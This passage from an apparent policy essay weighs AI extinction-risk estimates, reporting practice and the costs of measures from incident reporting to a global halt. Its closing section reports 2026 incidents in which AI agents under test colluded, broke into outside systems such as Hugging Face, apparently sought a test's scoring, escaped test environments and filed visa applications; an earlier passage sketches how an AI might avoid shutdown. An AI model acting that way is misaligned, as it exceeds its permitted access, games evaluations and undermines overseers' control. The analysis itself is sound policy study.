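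The experiments are less useful to an editor than they seem, because extinction stories could displace more than readers' concern about other AI harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A newspaper with one AI reporter can't investigate a faulty welfare algorithm during the week that reporter spends on Coxon. Readers may be as worried about such algorithms as before, but they won't learn that this one is faulty.

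### Wording the odds

A probability of catastrophe means little unless readers know which event it refers to, by when, whose estimate it is, and how widely other informed people's estimates vary. Reporters often leave out at least one of these. Axios listed Hubinger's figure alongside Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20% chance of extinction and a 25% chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly." The outcome Amodei described could be much milder than extinction, and only Hubinger's figure came with a deadline.

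Even careful critics can misreport these estimates. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that such percentages sound scientific without having data behind them. But she describes Hubinger's estimate as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, when he had said "within the next decade," which shortens the period from about ten years to about four. She may have confused it with Coxon's warning, which did refer to the end of the decade.

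The table shows how a reporter could fix some common phrases using the estimates given earlier.

| Common wording | What it leaves out | More informative wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Experts warn of extinction" | How likely they think it is | "In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%, with no deadline" |
| "Experts dismiss extinction fears" | That many skeptics don't put the chance at zero | "Eleven skeptics who studied the question for eight weeks gave a median chance of about 1 in 830 that AI would cause extinction or a million-year collapse by 2100" |
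| "AI has a 10% chance of killing us all" | Whose estimate it is, the deadline and the disagreement | "One Anthropic researcher puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, while superforecasters in 2022 gave a median of 0.38% by 2100" |

A reporter could describe the same survey with "experts warn" or "experts dismiss", and either phrase alone would leave out half the result. A single average can also hide disagreement, so an article about the adversarial collaboration should give both groups' medians. People answer differently when asked for percentages than when asked for odds, so it also helps to print both forms and compare the risk with a familiar one of similar size.

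Reporters should ask reassuring sources, as well as alarming ones, for their probability of AI catastrophe. Some, like Narayanan and Kapoor, will refuse on principle. An article can then report the refusal and the reason, without implying that the source puts the probability at zero.

People can also easily drop the word "could" when they repeat a warning. Davila Montenegro (2026) worries in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that people will repeat Coxon's conditional warning as a date. Predicting that AI will have dangerous abilities by 2030 is different from predicting that someone will deploy it, that it will defeat every safeguard, and that it will then kill everyone. A journalist can ask a source which of these predictions they have evidence for.

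Chivers recommends making predictions that can turn out wrong. He ended his UnHerd essay with three, including a 65% chance that Britain would have fewer than 50,000 confirmed COVID-19 deaths by April 2021. Britain had more than 120,000 by then. Readers could check that forecast in a way they could not check "don't panic yet." No one can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to learn from it. But reporters can ask both worried and skeptical sources what they expect AI systems to do in the next year, then publish how those predictions turned out.

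## Which policies a skeptic's number supports

A legislature has to settle on one set of rules for everyone, whereas a newspaper can print a 0.12% estimate beside a 20% one and let readers consider both. One skeptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration thought settling on one policy was easier than it sounds, writing that there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity will die, because both are far too high.

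Whether that is right depends on how much the response costs. If it is right, officials can stop arguing about probabilities and carry out the response.

### The break-even test

With a life valued at $10 million, a measure that costs every American $1 pays for itself if it lowers each person's risk of death by one in ten million. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.12%, that reduction is 1/12,000 of the risk. The table shows the share of the risk that a measure must remove to pay for itself, at different costs per person.

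| Cost per American | Total cost | If the risk is 0.12% | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $340 million | 0.008% | 0.001% | 0.00005% |
| $100 | $34 billion | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| $850 | $290 billion | 7% | 0.85% | 0.04% |
| $8,500 | $2.9 trillion | 71% | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| $85,000 | $29 trillion | Impossible | 85% | 4% |

The $850 measure costs a little under 1% of GDP, and the $8,500 measure costs that much every year for a decade. In the skeptic's example, 40% of people survive, which raises all these shares by two-thirds but doesn't change how they compare.

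For a measure to be worth its cost, someone who puts the risk at 1% needs it to remove 25 times as large a share of that risk as someone at 25% does. The two will disagree only about measures whose effect falls between their break-even points. For the $1 measure, those points are one part in 100,000 for the skeptic and one part in 2.5 million for the person at 25%. Hardly anyone who thinks the measure works at all would put its effect that low, so both should support it. For the $8,500 measure, the points are 8.5% and 0.34%. Plenty of serious proposals might remove 2% or 5% of the risk, and at that price only the person at 25% should support them.

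The skeptic's remark is true of cheap measures but not of expensive ones. It fits current American policy fairly well because nearly everything governments have adopted so far is cheap.

The remark also shows a common habit of sorting probabilities into "low" and "too high." In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. The skeptic, by contrast, calls 1% too high. An official can't use either label to decide which measures to adopt without knowing what those measures would cost.

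### Cheap measures

Rules requiring companies to report AI incidents are probably the best value for money. A government office that employed 200 people at $250,000 each to collect and study the reports would cost $50 million a year, or about 15 cents per American. Companies would also have to spend time writing the reports.

California already has such a rule. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* describes laws that New York and Illinois have passed on the same subjects. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine these companies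 and tell them to restrict or recall a model.

The federal government relies on promises. President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks. Its leaders have told companies they will not tolerate "delayed notification". But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It has until mid-February to decide how the government should handle AI.

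Whistleblower protection costs even less, and it gives officials a way to learn what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 includes some protections, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify.

Government testing costs more because it requires specialists and can delay a product's release. A June 2026 executive order lets companies give national security agencies early access to their most capable systems for up to 30 days. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that companies can decline and that the agencies have no power to approve or block a launch.

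Outside audits are the main promise in the White House accord of September 29, 2026. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company pledged to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors' work.

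The accord also doesn't define who may audit or what counts as independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a company could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favorable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does leave this gap. California has begun to address it with two new laws. SB 813 sets up state-approved auditors, with the criteria for approval due in May 2027, and AB 1405 creates a mandatory register of AI auditors from 2029. Moses notes that neither law requires a company to undergo an audit.

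A measure that doesn't reduce the risk fails the break-even test even if it is cheap. So for a skeptic, officials would do better to improve existing measures than to look for stronger ones. For example, defining who counts as an independent auditor costs almost nothing, and without a definition the audits might not reduce the risk at all.

### Licenses, release restrictions and a halt

No American law sets a safety standard that an advanced model must meet before its release, but California may change that. In November 2026 a state agency recommended that California set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown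 and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. Together these powers would come close to a licensing requirement. The state has not yet adopted them, and Moses expects federal resistance because a Justice Department task force already targets California's AI laws.

The most drastic proposal is MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, and runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval. Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025, took four to five times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips outside a monitored facility.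 Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

The treaty would also restrict research, because a limit on computing power alone would become less effective over time. Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability about threefold each year. At that rate, in five years a developer could do with 10<sup>24</sup> operations what now takes more than 200 times as many, and eventually a home computer would be powerful enough to build a dangerous AI.

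Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up useful AI systems, hurt industry and financial markets, and end America's lead in AI. They think a 10% chance of extinction justifies this. For a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.12%, a halt that cost Americans 1% of their income for ten years would be worthwhile only if it removed about 70% of that risk. At the same annual cost, a halt that lasted decades wouldn't be worthwhile even if it removed all of it.

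The table below lists the measures roughly in order of cost and shows what society loses by adopting each one if AI was never going to cause a catastrophe.

| Measure | Loss if the danger was never real | How easily officials can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Some lawsuits and leaked trade secrets | Easily |
| Incident reporting | Staff time | Easily |
| Government testing | Testers' salaries and short delays | Easily |
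| Outside audits | Fees, which weigh most on small companies | Easily |
| Licensing | Delayed products and fewer new companies | Partly, since companies that closed may not return |
| Restrictions on release | Research and products that outsiders would have built | Mostly, since a company can release the model later |
| A halt to development | Years of economic and medical progress | Officials can lift it but can't recover the lost years |

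The stricter policy is sometimes easier to reverse. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them, and no law can get them all back. A skeptic who is unsure about a particular model could reasonably support delaying publication by a few months while opposing a permanent ban.

### Justifying a rule to the people who pay for it

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to coercive measures doesn't depend on cost. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject." This matters most when a rule imposes large costs on a few. Their example is a restriction on openly released models. The companies and researchers who rely on such models would lose a great deal, and the government would have to justify the loss to them with a probability nobody can demonstrate.

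Scher and colleagues answer a similar objection by pointing to nuclear power, where governments impose strict rules to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10% risk and would kill far fewer people. The comparison is weaker than it seems because engineers can use records of past failures, such as how often a reactor's valves have failed, to support their estimates, and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophe.

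One problem with the objection is that a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. Another is that if the state waits for an estimate that no reasonable person rejects, it will probably never act. The state can instead choose rules that people with very different estimates would all accept.

We can find these rules with the break-even test. A reporting rule that costs $1 a head and removes 1% of the risk is worth its cost to anyone who puts the risk above one in 100,000. Every median in the surveys of this century's risk is above that, though Thorstad's one in five million is not. A licensing system that costs $850 a head and also removes 1% of the risk is worth its cost only to people who put the risk above 0.85%. Many reasonable people put it lower, and they could fairly complain that the state had sided with their opponents if it adopted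 the system.

People who put the risk at zero can also support reporting rules, because officials can justify the rules without mentioning extinction. Managers at a hospital or a software company want to know when an AI system has broken into their computers, whatever they think about extinction. The same reasoning applies to audits that check whether a system stays inside its test environment. By contrast, a ban on large training runs has little point unless the resulting systems might be extremely dangerous.

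### Measures that could backfire

A safety measure can also add to the danger. If only the largest companies can afford to comply with a rule, fewer companies will control powerful AI. If a rule keeps capable models from the public, people who defend computer networks may lose a tool that criminals and hostile governments still have. A country that pauses alone may fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause.

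The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose raises the sharpest concerns about government power, because governments would track chips, watch training runs and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse because without a treaty, somewhere between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a serious argument for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but a skeptic who expects it in 2200 would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may be more than a century away.

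Side effects matter more when the original risk is small. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.12% thinks any measure can reduce it by at most 0.12 percentage points. If a worldwide halt also created a 0.1-point chance of a permanent dictatorship, and she considered that as bad as extinction, the net gain would be only 0.02 points even if the halt worked perfectly. For someone at 20%, it would be 19.9 points. So two people can agree about a halt's side effects and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to support it.

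### What a delay gives up

The biggest drawback of a halt may be that people miss out on AI's benefits. Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth.

In his first model, each extra year of AI use raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of ending the world. Society should continue as long as

(yearly risk) × (value of a year of life) < (growth rate)

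where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. For Americans today the multiple is about 6. At a yearly risk of 2%, the left side is 12%, so society should never start. At 1% it is 6%, and society should go ahead until people are so rich that the multiple reaches 10.

How long society runs the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. When risk aversion is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, so society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. When it is 2, satisfaction has an upper limit, and society stops after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

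Jones's second model suits a skeptic better because the risk comes all at once. If *U*<sub>0</sub> is the expected welfare of a world without the technology and *U*<sub>AI</sub> is the welfare of a world that adopts it and survives, the highest acceptable risk is

*δ*\* = 1 − *U*<sub>0</sub>/*U*<sub>AI</sub>

The table gives this maximum for a society whose consumption would otherwise grow by 2% a year.

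| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the yearly death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If the satisfaction people get from wealth has a limit, they would accept only a small risk of extinction, even for infinite wealth. They would accept a large risk for much longer lives, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both reduce their chance of dying. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

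A skeptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% or 1% should use the technology in every case in the table. Someone who puts it at 25% should refuse the technology at the two higher levels of risk aversion, unless it also lengthens lives. The skeptic who saw "no difference" between 1% and 25% was therefore wrong about the biggest decision, whether to build the technology.

Jones's equations justify some risk of extinction even if growth stays far below 10%, as skeptics who think the world changes slowly may expect. At a risk aversion of 2, a permanent rise in growth from 2% to 3% would justify a 1.5% risk, and a rise to just 2.1% would justify 0.19%. People who care a lot about the distant future should accept less risk. When Jones gives future welfare much more weight and leaves out gains in lifespan, the acceptable risk at the highest level of risk aversion falls to 0.9%, even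 for infinite consumption. Under those assumptions, a skeptic who puts the risk of extinction at 1% would have to reject it.

These results compare using AI with never using it, but most proposals for a pause involve a delay, which the same equations can also assess. At a risk aversion of 2, if AI would bring 10% growth and leave lifespans unchanged, waiting a year is about as bad as a 0.19% risk of extinction. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.12% shouldn't wait even if the year would remove all of it. A skeptic who puts it at 1% should wait if the year would remove at least 18% of the risk, or at least 64% if AI would also halve the death rate. TomHoulden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's model to pauses and, after correcting an error in the code in 2025, found that some pause is best in certain cases.

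Jones warns that safety work may lower the risk and that it may be best to delay AI until the risk stops falling. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would dispute. In both of his models, a precaution that removes some of the risk without slowing growth, such as an audit, leaves society better off.

### Agreed triggers

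People who disagree about the risk today may still agree about what would change their minds. A government can use that agreement to make a staged commitment, adopting cheap measures now and announcing which evidence would lead it to take a stronger step.

In the earlier illustration, a skeptic at 1% would move to 3.37% if the answer to one question were yes and to 0.41% if it were no. Suppose a licensing system costs $850 per person and removes 0.5% of the risk. At 1%, it is worth $500 per person to her, so she opposes it. A yes would raise that value to about $1,700, and a no would lower it to about $200. She can therefore promise now to support licensing if the answer is yes, without giving up her present view. This gives a worried colleague a commitment that would otherwise take years of argument after the evidence had arrived.

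The evidence has to be specific. One candidate from the collaboration was a finding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. "Avoid shutdown" might mean renting servers from several companies so that a new copy starts whenever someone deletes an old one, or it might mean breaking into secure data centers and hiding there, which is much harder. Unless the two sides agree on a definition beforehand, each will choose the one that suits it.

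Someone also has to notice the evidence. Moses complains that companies' risk reports underestimate threats and leave out important incidents. If that is true, a trigger that depends on those reports may never go off. The value of incident reporting, testing and whistleblower protection therefore goes beyond the risk they remove directly, because the later stages depend on them.

Scher and colleagues also propose a staged plan, which begins with transparency and confidence-building between countries and ends in the full treaty. But they tie its stages more to political will than to evidence, and they doubt that waiting is safe. Nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, and a halt has to come before someone trains that system. Chips also spread in the meantime, which makes a later halt harder to enforce. This is the best argument against triggers, and it is stronger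 the faster one expects AI to improve. A government can partly answer it by preparing for a halt, for example by recording where large numbers of chips are. California's proposed shutdown power is a similar preparation, since it would impose little burden until an official used it.

A staged commitment should also include rules for when a measure ends. Scher and colleagues would lift the halt once researchers had years of success with alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked. Before then, governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the technology. A skeptic who fears that these conditions would never be met to everyone's satisfaction could instead ask for a restriction to expire on a fixed date unless new evidence supports renewing it.

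### The 2026 incidents

Some evidence already exists. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic later disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet, and they discounted signs that their surroundings were real. California officials count dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

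A test of an Anthropic model led to the federal task force's first action. The model submitted visa applications during the test, according to a State Department spokesman quoted by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

How much these incidents should raise a skeptic's probability depends on how much more likely they are in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that isn't. If she thinks they were twice as likely, her odds double, and 0.12% becomes 0.24%. To reach 1%, she would have to think them more than eight times as likely. That ratio seems too high, because careless test setups and capable hacking agents would produce break-ins in a safe world too. None of these accounts describes a system that went on to survive by itself and defeat attempts to switch it off.

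How much a skeptic should raise her estimate depends on why it was low. If she assumed that AI systems would stay within the limits of their tasks, she has lost a large part of her case and should more than double her estimate. If she accepted that systems would misbehave but thought it very hard to kill everyone, she has learned much less. If she relies on society to respond in time, the evidence is mixed. Companies and governments reacted within months, and the companies promised controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But those promises are voluntary, and the companies made them only after real break-ins.

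A skeptic who raises her estimate of the risk from 0.12% to 0.24% should be willing to pay twice as much for the same measure. An $850 measure would have to remove 3.5% of the risk instead of 7%, and a modest licensing system might achieve that. The incidents strengthen the case more for audits and reporting rules, because the break-ins did harm that such measures could reduce even if no catastrophe ever comes. A halt of several years would still cost her far more than it could save.
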